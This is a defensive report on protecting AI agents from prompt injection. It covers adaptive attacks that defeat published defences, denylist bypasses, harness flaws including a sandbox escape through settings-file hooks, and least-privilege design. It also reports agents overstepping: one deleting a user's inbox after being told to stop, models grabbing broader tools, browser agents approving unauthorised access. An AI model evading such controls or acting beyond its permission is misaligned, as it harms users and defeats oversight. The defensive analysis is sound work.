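In **adversarial training**, developers attack their own model, keep the attacks that work and retrain the model to resist them. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The method's weakness is that the model learns from the collected attacks, which may vary little even if there are many of them.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested both versions with three attacks from neither collection. In the worst case,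 the attacks hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. These rates are high by design, because the researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

They attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attack tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reword it, so retraining fixed the same few weaknesses thousands of times. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

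**Instruction priority** is another form of training, which teaches the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a web page or file. When two commands conflict, the model becomes more likely to follow the higher-ranked one. However, the model has to infer a command's source from the text, so an attacker can write an injection that looks like a message from the developer.

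**Marking untrusted text** needs no retraining. The harness puts markers in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking helps the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, but the model can still follow instructions in the untrusted part.

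**Input classifiers** are separate models that inspect content before the main model reads it and flag or discard anything that looks like an injection. An attacker can fool a classifier too, often with text that looks harmless out of context. A strict classifier also discards information the user needs. In one test described by Help Net Security, a classifier called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction.

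### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of defences against hidden instructions often report that almost no attacks get through, but they usually test against a fixed list of known attacks or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build models and defences themselves.

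In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes injections, scores how close each comes to success, and uses the scores to write better ones. In one version, a language model writes the injections and the researchers train it on the scores. Another keeps the best candidates and has a language model vary them. A third uses the target model's internal calculations to choose changes. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

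| Kind of defence | Defence | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success, against as little as 1% with fixed attacks |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% with fixed attacks |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Input classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
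| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The hidden tests rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, tests whether a model can repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text. The attackers got past this by redefining the task without disrupting the test. Against the trained models, most successful attacks imitated instructions from the developer, which is the weakness of instruction priority.

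The human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them competed against one program, but real attackers can also pool their efforts.

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. They were also measured against attackers with large computing budgets and many attempts. In the tests of input classifiers, the attack program received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider might not see. Nasr and colleagues defend the large budgets by arguing that security should not depend on attackers being unwilling to rent computers for a day. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of security,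 but they do not show that every later model is equally weak.

### How far robustness has improved

Some newer models resist known attacks very well. The security firm Gray Swan tests models with injections that worked in its public contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

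Progress has been uneven between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's rate hardly changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5 scored 4.8% on it, so figures from different versions cannot show a trend.

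Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error. The tool made 200 attempts at each coding or computer-use scenario. The browser test used ten attempts per scenario, with attacks that testers had first developed against an older model. The table shows results for Fable 5.1 with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards, which are classifiers that inspect incoming content. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a classifier that judges the agent's actions.

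| Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

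In the coding results, all the stronger attacker's successes came through the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's service passes requests to that model when a safety classifier flags them as related to cybersecurity. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the new model may be much more robust than 56.87% suggests. But the classifier determined which requests the new model answered, and it may have sent the most dangerous ones to the old model. Users face the combined risk in any case, because an older model still in service can be exploited, much like an unpatched copy of a program.

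Like Fable 5.1, Opus 5 did badly in this test. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, which had looked nearly immune to fixed attacks in July.

OpenAI's models score higher against attacks typed by a user than against attacks hidden in content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's October tests. Its score for hidden instructions was 97.13%, which Cross takes from a blog's analysis of the system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6. These scores are not comparable with Anthropic's, because the attacks differ. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks in simulated office work on leading models from every provider, including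 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^(number of attempts)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

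Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some set-ups are much easier to attack than others, so repeated failures suggest that the attacker is facing a hard one. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed against one set-up in 100 and never succeed against the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 1%, and 100 attempts at the same randomly chosen set-up still have only a 1% chance of producing any success.

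An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on earlier ones. A success rate measured with fixed attacks can therefore badly understate the risk, as it did for the twelve defences.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would hijack ten agents on average at a 1% success rate. If the agents all run the same model, the outcomes may be closely linked, so that the email usually fails everywhere but occasionally hijacks a large share of them. A hijacked agent may then attack others. Cross describes simulations in which OpenAI's testers found injections that made agents copy the injection into emails, files and chat messages.

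Detection and limits on attempts help the defender. A limit of ten attempts keeps the chance of success at about 10% when each attempt has a 1% chance. Now suppose instead that there is no limit, but that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who stops the attack. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being stopped is then:

success rate ÷ (success rate + detection rate − success rate × detection rate)

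This gives 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or about 17%. With a 1% chance of detection, the result would be about 50%. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. These measures work only on attempts that reach the defender. An attacker can practise privately on a publicly available coding agent, then send the real target a single injection that already works on a similar set-up.

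### When is a low success rate good enough?

The case for relying on better models is partly that real attackers typically have fewer advantages than those in tests. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers typically do not know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts may give them away. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with both layers of safeguards on, compared with 3.7% without them. SC Media notes that the best-known injection attacks are still mostly research demonstrations. An agent that summarises public news or suggests labels for bug reports can make an occasional mistake without much harm. Refusing to use it until the attack success rate reached zero would give up a useful tool for little extra safety.

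Critics reply that a test covers only the attacks its designers thought to include, and a determined attacker will look for others. Dongol points out that a benchmark cannot show that no attack succeeds. Even if the 110 browser scenarios in Anthropic's September test were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios were not a random sample, and an attacker will not choose attacks at random either. PYMNTS likewise calls a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension a meaningful risk.

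Injection attempts may also become more common. SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The article advises security teams to assume that an attacker will eventually control the model and to limit the damage with controls outside it.

The critics' case is strongest where a single successful attack can cause serious and lasting harm. In the running example, anyone can file a bug report, and a leaked release key could let an attacker send malicious software to everyone who uses the project. A better model would reduce the number of leaks, but the maintainer could not know how many tries the next attacker would need. The same uncertainty matters much less for the agent that only suggests labels, because a person can correct a wrong label in seconds.

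## What can configuration policy prevent?

The model may not refuse every hidden instruction, but a maintainer can still write rules that the harness applies to whatever the model requests. These rules work well when they switch off a whole tool or a risky mode, but much less well when they try to recognise harmful commands by their wording.

### Instructions and enforced settings

A project folder often holds both instructions and settings, and people confuse them. In Claude Code, CLAUDE.md contains standing instructions for the model, while settings.json contains rules for the harness. The maintainer has to put a ban on uploads in settings.json for the harness to enforce it, because a ban in CLAUDE.md is only more text in the prompt.

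Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls an instruction to an agent a preference and an enforced rule a control. He thinks people most often lose control of agents by confusing advice with enforcement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes such a case. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A rule in the harness requiring approval for deletions could have held each one until she answered.

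### Allow, deny and ask rules

Claude Code's deny rules block a tool call, its ask rules require the user's approval, and its allow rules let the call run without approval. The harness checks them in that order, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

A single shell command can contain several smaller ones, and the harness checks each part. The maintainer in the running example might deny uploads, require approval for replies, and allow the project's tests:

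| What the agent requests | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | Runs them |
| Post a reply to a bug report | Waits for the maintainer |
| Run the tests and upload the results | Refuses, because one part matches the ban |
| Run the tests and delete old files | Asks, because no rule allows the deletion |

The last row assumes Claude Code's manual mode, which runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking and requests approval for most other commands that no rule covers. In auto mode, a classifier reviews these requests in the user's place. If the harness cannot parse a command, it safely defaults to asking for approval rather than treating the command as read-only.

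Rules can come from five places. Anthropic ranks them as follows, from highest to lowest:

1. managed settings, which an organisation sets for its members
2. options given when the program starts
3. a user's private settings for one project
4. the project's shared settings
5. a user's general settings

For most settings, a value set at a higher level overrides one set at a lower level. But permission lists combine across levels, so a deny rule at any level holds even if another level allows the same call. An organisation can configure Claude Code to ignore everyone else's permission rules and disable the mode that skips approval prompts.

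"Mods", add-ons that run inside Claude Code, are an exception. If a machine has neither managed settings nor an organisation's login, a mod the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. If it has either, the deny rule holds by default.

Settings that arrive with a project need extra care, because a stranger may have written them. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent, but applies its allow rules only after the user trusts the folder. Since version 2.1.257, a project's settings also cannot switch on the mode that skips prompts.

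### Why denylists miss so much

The maintainer's ban on uploads is a small denylist, a list of commands that the harness should refuse. Chen and Lin (2026) tested how well such lists work in *One Goal, Many Commands*. They collected 1,709 denylists containing a total of 13,332 rules from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode.

A deny rule looks at the text of a command, but the harm lies in what the command does. Chen and Lin therefore distinguish a command from an operation, which is an effect such as deleting a certain file or displaying its contents. A list fully blocks an operation only if this condition holds:

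for every command that can perform the operation, at least one rule matches that command

A list of blocked commands prevents an action only if it matches every command that can perform that action. Computers offer many ways to do the same thing, so a list can contain all the obvious commands and still fail.

Chen and Lin could not ask each author what a list was for, so they assumed that an author who blocked at least one command for an operation wanted to stop that operation altogether. They then examined the commands installed on a standard Debian Linux system. A language model read each command's documentation and suggested ways to use it for any of seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing access rights and changing ownership.

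A program ran each suggestion in a sandbox and checked the result. To test whether a command could read a file, for instance, it put a unique string in the file and looked for that string in the command's output. If a suggestion failed, the model had up to five chances to correct it.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block an operation missed at least one command that performs it, depending on the operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub did better on four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 of these projects, and the failure rate stayed above 44% in every group. Chen and Lin counted only bypasses that had worked in the sandbox, but the model is unlikely to have found every bypass, so the true rates are probably higher.

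The researchers found statistical support for two reasons that commands get past the lists. The first is that list authors overlook less familiar commands. For most operations, the fewer Debian users had a command installed, the more likely it was to get past the lists. List authors also seem to leave out commands with several uses, because the agent needs them for ordinary work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the others. The evidence for the second reason is weaker, because a command that can do more things will get past more lists even if nobody left it out on purpose.

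Completing the lists would be a large job. To block file reading fully, an author would have to add 217 commands on average. Blocking writing would take 97, and blocking changes to access rights only 3. Fully blocking every operation that a list already targeted would take 180 additions on average and up to 603. This average is below 217 because many lists do not target reading. The agent would need some of the added commands, and each new program on the computer could bring further gaps.

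Experts also miss programs when they write configuration policies. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, which it always sends for review. Chen and Lin found that a common program was missing from the list and reported the omission to Anthropic.

An ask rule or the default prompt may still stop a command that gets past a denylist. Chen and Lin give this little weight because users approve most requests. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Chen and Lin also assume that the attacker knows the rules and can choose the agent's commands. Knowing the rules is realistic for an open-source project, which often publishes its settings along with its code. The whole search cost $25 and took three hours, so an attacker could afford to repeat it.

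An agent making an honest mistake is a different case, because it will usually use the ordinary form of a command. Anthropic similarly says that a command rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary" around the program. The same reasoning applies to network commands such as uploads, although Chen and Lin did not test them.

An allowlist names the few commands that may run, which makes an omission less serious. If the maintainer forgets a harmless command, the agent has to ask or go without it, but no secret leaks. An entry that is too broad is still dangerous. Some development tools are meant to start other programs, and Anthropic warns that a rule allowing such a tool also allows whatever it starts.

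Denying a whole tool avoids the problem of wording, since the tool disappears from the model's view, but another tool may still have the same effect. If Claude Code's web-fetching tool is denied, an agent can still reach the internet through the shell. To prevent all uploads, a maintainer would have to either control the network connection itself or deny the shell as well, which would leave a coding agent unable to run tests.

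### Rules about consequences

Yan tested rules about consequences, which people without technical training care about more than commands. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying an airport lounge pass.

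One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

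| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved or rejected each action themselves (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved, net of the time spent writing the rules, was not statistically significant.

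Most of the rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions without any further decision, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Every attempt to access private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any required actions. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule, though they could not have known that every attempt would be overreach when they wrote their rules.

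The results show that "ask" protects a user only if the user then refuses. They do not show that writing rules makes people more lenient. Participants in the rules group saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask", so their approval rate covers a different selection of decisions. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the original random assignment. The gap was similar without them, at 25.0 points, but the group then had only 16 people. No real money or data was at stake, and the four categories were too broad for people to write precise rules.

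Applying such rules to real tools is also harder than in the simulation, where Yan had assigned each action to a category beforehand. Yan separately built a program that uses a language model to label a tool's likely consequences from its name, description and inputs. When Yan simulated "never" rules with these labels, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The program does not examine individual calls, so it cannot distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a dangerous one. Yan did not test it on tools with misleading descriptions.

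### Rules that the harness failed to apply

Even a well-written rule can fail if the harness code that checks it has a defect. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), before version 2.1.7 Claude Code could read a file that the user had denied it access to by going through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another file. Claude Code now checks both the path the agent requests and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do.

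Wiz's *CVE-2026-25724* rates this flaw 7.5 (high) under version 3.1 of CVSS but 2.3 (low) under version 4. Whether an operator who patches only "high" flaws fixes this one could therefore depend on which version they use.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes a more dangerous flaw of the same kind in Google's Gemini CLI, the one with the maximum severity score. Operators could list the shell commands that the agent was allowed to run. But in a mode meant to run without approval prompts, Gemini CLI ignored which commands were listed, so permission for one harmless shell command became permission for any. Google had recommended a strict list for agents that sort public bug reports, and operators who followed this advice in that mode had far less protection than they thought.

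Version 0.39.1 made Gemini CLI apply the list in that mode too. Google warned that some workflows might now fail silently until operators corrected their lists. A list that has never taken effect may contain mistakes nobody has noticed. An operator can detect both an ignored list and a mistaken one by asking the agent to do something harmless that the policy forbids and checking that the harness refuses.

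Claude Code can also drop a rule because of a typing mistake. In an interactive session, it shows a dialog warning the user about a broken settings file, but in an unattended run it doesn't. Unless the broken file is an organisation's managed settings, Claude Code skips the faulty part and continues, so a missing comma could remove the maintainer's ban on uploads.

### Settings files as targets

Anyone who can write to a settings file can change what the agent is allowed to do, or make the harness run a program. The Gemini CLI advisory covers a second flaw of this type. In unattended runs, the harness automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its configuration. A stranger who proposed a change for the agent to review could therefore include the configuration in that change. According to a report by the security firm Novee, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), this led to commands running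 on the host computer before the agent's sandbox had started.

Claude Code had a flaw that let an attacker use a settings file to escape the sandbox. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox protected one of the project's settings files but failed to protect another if that file did not exist at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at set moments. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hooks would run outside the sandbox with the user's access. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. MITRE's official vulnerability records, *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) and *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), listed no exploitation of either Claude Code flaw when they appeared in February.

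Project settings can cause trouble even when the software has no defect. They override a user's general settings, so a project can turn hooks back on for a user who has turned them off for all projects. Anthropic therefore advises people who run Claude Code unattended on someone else's project to turn hooks off in the command that starts it, because options in that command override the project's settings. These users can also tell the harness to ignore the project's settings.

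### OpenClaw on the open internet

Many operators never change the default settings, so an unsafe default can expose many of them. In many OpenClaw installations, the gateway accepted connections from any network, although the software's defaults suited a developer on a single computer. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 of these reportedly had serious security risks, and attackers could reportedly use known flaws to run commands on more than 15,000. These counts are second-hand, so they are best read as a sign of scale.

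An operator can change a setting to close the gateway to outside connections, which keeps most strangers from reaching any flaws in it, including undiscovered ones. The gateway still needs patching. For example, Li and colleagues describe a flaw that let a malicious web page reach the gateway through a browser on the same computer, even if the gateway accepted only local connections.

### What an operator can do before a patch arrives

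Changing a setting is usually the fastest response to a newly discovered flaw. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits without a restart. If the maintainer hears that a connected tool server has a flaw, a single deny rule can make all of that server's tools unavailable from the next tool call onwards. The only drawbacks are the time it takes to write the rule and the loss of the tools, and the maintainer can delete the rule once the vendor releases a patch.

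An administrator can distribute a rule to every managed machine in an organisation, though rules sent from Anthropic's web console reach running sessions on a schedule, and a few settings take effect only after a restart. A team can also keep its shared settings under version control so that colleagues can review a change before it applies.

### Where a policy is enough

Configuration policy fixes **unsafe settings** directly, but somebody has to notice them first. An operator can close an exposed gateway or forbid the mode that skips approvals, and managed settings stop individual users from undoing the change.

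Policy also helps against error and overreach. A ban on deletion commands will catch many accidents, because an agent that isn't trying to evade the ban will usually write the command in its ordinary form. The protection is weaker if the agent looks for another way to finish its task after a refusal, or if the rule is set to "ask" and the user approves the command.

A policy can switch off the feature affected by a **code defect** until the defect is patched, but the policy may fail completely if the defect is in the part of the harness that applies the rules.

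A configuration policy does not make the model harder to manipulate through prompt injection. The main weakness of command rules is that an attacker who controls the model's requests can keep trying commands until one matches no rule. Removing whole tools is more effective because it reduces what a manipulated agent can do. In the running example, however, the maintainer cannot remove everything an attacker could use, because the agent needs the shell to run tests and the internet to download packages.

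A policy can keep out a malicious component, such as a plug-in, if the operator rejects it before it loads. Once a plug-in is running its own code, it can act without making the tool calls that the rules apply to.

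## What can restricting permissions prevent?

A rule in the harness fails when an attacker finds a command that the rule does not match. Withholding access avoids this problem because the service that receives the request refuses it. If the agent in the running example has no release key, it cannot publish a release with any command.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The passage, reproduced in Levchenko's security course slides, *Principles* (2017), gives two main reasons for this. Restricting privileges limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

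Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, an agent starts with no access and gets only the permissions that somebody can justify. If an operator forgets to grant a permission the agent needs, the task fails and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition may never come to light in normal use.

Access tokens, which programs present to a service in place of a password, often violate both principles. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository instead of two. A token limited to reading the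 one repository would have stopped a reported attack in which instructions in a public repository led an agent to publish the user's private ones.

The same principle applies to accounts, data and tools. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that each agent should have its own account, so that it does not inherit all of its user's permissions. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend limiting which records the agent can retrieve and storing backups where its credentials do not work. For tools, Help Net Security reports that they consider refusal by default the most important design pattern for securing agents. This counts as permission restriction only if the service behind the tools refuses the requests.

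### Credentials that expire

The maintainer could issue a token that expires after an hour and lets the agent read bug reports and post replies in one repository. If a malicious plug-in copies the token after ten minutes, the thief has 50 minutes to post replies. A stolen release key with no expiry date would let the thief publish malicious software until somebody noticed and revoked the key.

The service checks what a token covers and whether it has expired, so the same limits hold whether the token leaked through a harness defect, a hidden instruction or an honest mistake. Expiry also leaves the operator with fewer credentials to replace after a break-in. If an attacker uses a stolen token within seconds, expiry does little, and only the token's narrow scope limits the damage.

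An operator can also keep the credential away from the agent. A separate process holds it, adds it to the agent's requests and returns only the results. A sponsored article by a security vendor in SC Media warns that a manipulated agent might still direct such a request to an attacker's server, which would then receive the credential. A stricter version offers the agent a few fixed functions and builds each request itself, but the article found no single project that provided all of this.

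### How much excess access agents have

Many of the available figures cover software in general. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The gap between permissions granted and permissions used is very large, though some unused permissions are kept for emergencies.

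Excess access is also common in agents. *SkillScope* (2026) searched published skills for actions beyond what the task required. It confirmed such actions in thousands of skills, including 2,211 in the "tools" category, about a third of the total. Most of these actions came from the skills' written instructions rather than their program code.

Users often widen access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

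Excess access is a bigger problem because models sometimes use it when they don't need to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between more powerful tools and less powerful ones that were enough for the task. According to Parkinson and colleagues, six of the models chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of 544 scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Many models switched to broader tools after a setback. *FORTIS* (2026), which tested ordinary use without an attacker, found that a model may choose a more powerful tool just because the less powerful one lacks an optional feature.

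Models are even less dependable under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents on 50 attempts to make them misuse their access. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% against agents that planned first. An operator should therefore assume that a hijacked agent will use whatever access it has.

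### Removing one of three capabilities

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", argues that users can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination. He regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure. A single connection can supply all three. GitHub's tool server, for instance, could read public issues, access private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

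Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as sending information out. An agent that reads public bug reports and can delete the project's releases, but cannot send anything out, avoids Willison's trifecta but still breaks the Rule of Two.

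The maintainer in the running example could remove any one of the three capabilities:

| Removed | How | Work lost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent reads only text from the maintainers | Sorting and testing public bug reports, its main job | A downloaded package could contain hidden instructions |
| Secrets | The release keys are on another machine, and the agent's token covers only bug reports | Publishing releases and running tests that need a secret | An attacker could make the agent post false or abusive replies |
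| Outside communication | The agent has no internet access and drafts replies for a person to post | Immediate replies and downloading new packages | A person could post a draft without noticing a secret in it |

Removing the secrets disrupts the maintainer's work least, because the agent can sort bug reports without a release key. A second agent could publish releases, provided it never reads the reports or the first agent's summaries of them, since both can contain an attacker's instructions. The maintainer should therefore pass only something simple, such as a version number, from the first agent to the second.

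Many other agents need private data to do their job, so operators restrict outside communication instead. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, and users lose some functions. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk.

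It is difficult to block every route by which an agent could send data out. Willison describes an Anthropic product that could contact only approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own file service, so an attacker with an account there could receive stolen files. Researchers registered an expired web domain that a Salesforce product still trusted, which let them receive data sent there. An agent without access to a secret cannot leak it by any of these routes.

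### The confused deputy

Without the release keys, the agent can still post replies, because that is part of its job. GitHub cannot determine from a valid token whether the maintainer would want a particular reply. Restricting permissions limits the damage an agent can do, but it does not distinguish wanted from unwanted uses of a permission the task requires.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

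The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using. Narrower permissions would have solved only part of the problem. If the compiler had been able to write only to the statistics file, it could not have overwritten the billing records, but a user could still have made it overwrite the statistics.

Hardy's solution is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a particular object. The ticket both identifies the file and permits its use. To send the debugging output to a file, the user would have to provide a ticket for that file, and this user would not have had one for the billing file.

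### Browser agents that approved access

An agent that browses the web in its user's signed-in session can become a confused deputy too. It acts with the user's authority, but a web page can influence what it does. Hossen (2026) tested this in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, using a private web server and agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about billing exports. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as a required first step. The agent followed a link and approved an outside program's request for access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address that would receive the account's future billing events.

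Hossen compared two defences. The first was an instruction telling the model that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The second was a gate in the service. Before the agent started, the gate received a list of what the task authorised, which specified the outside program and the account for an access request, and the address for billing events. The service refused anything not on the list.

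| Defence | Unauthorised actions completed | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gate in the service | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

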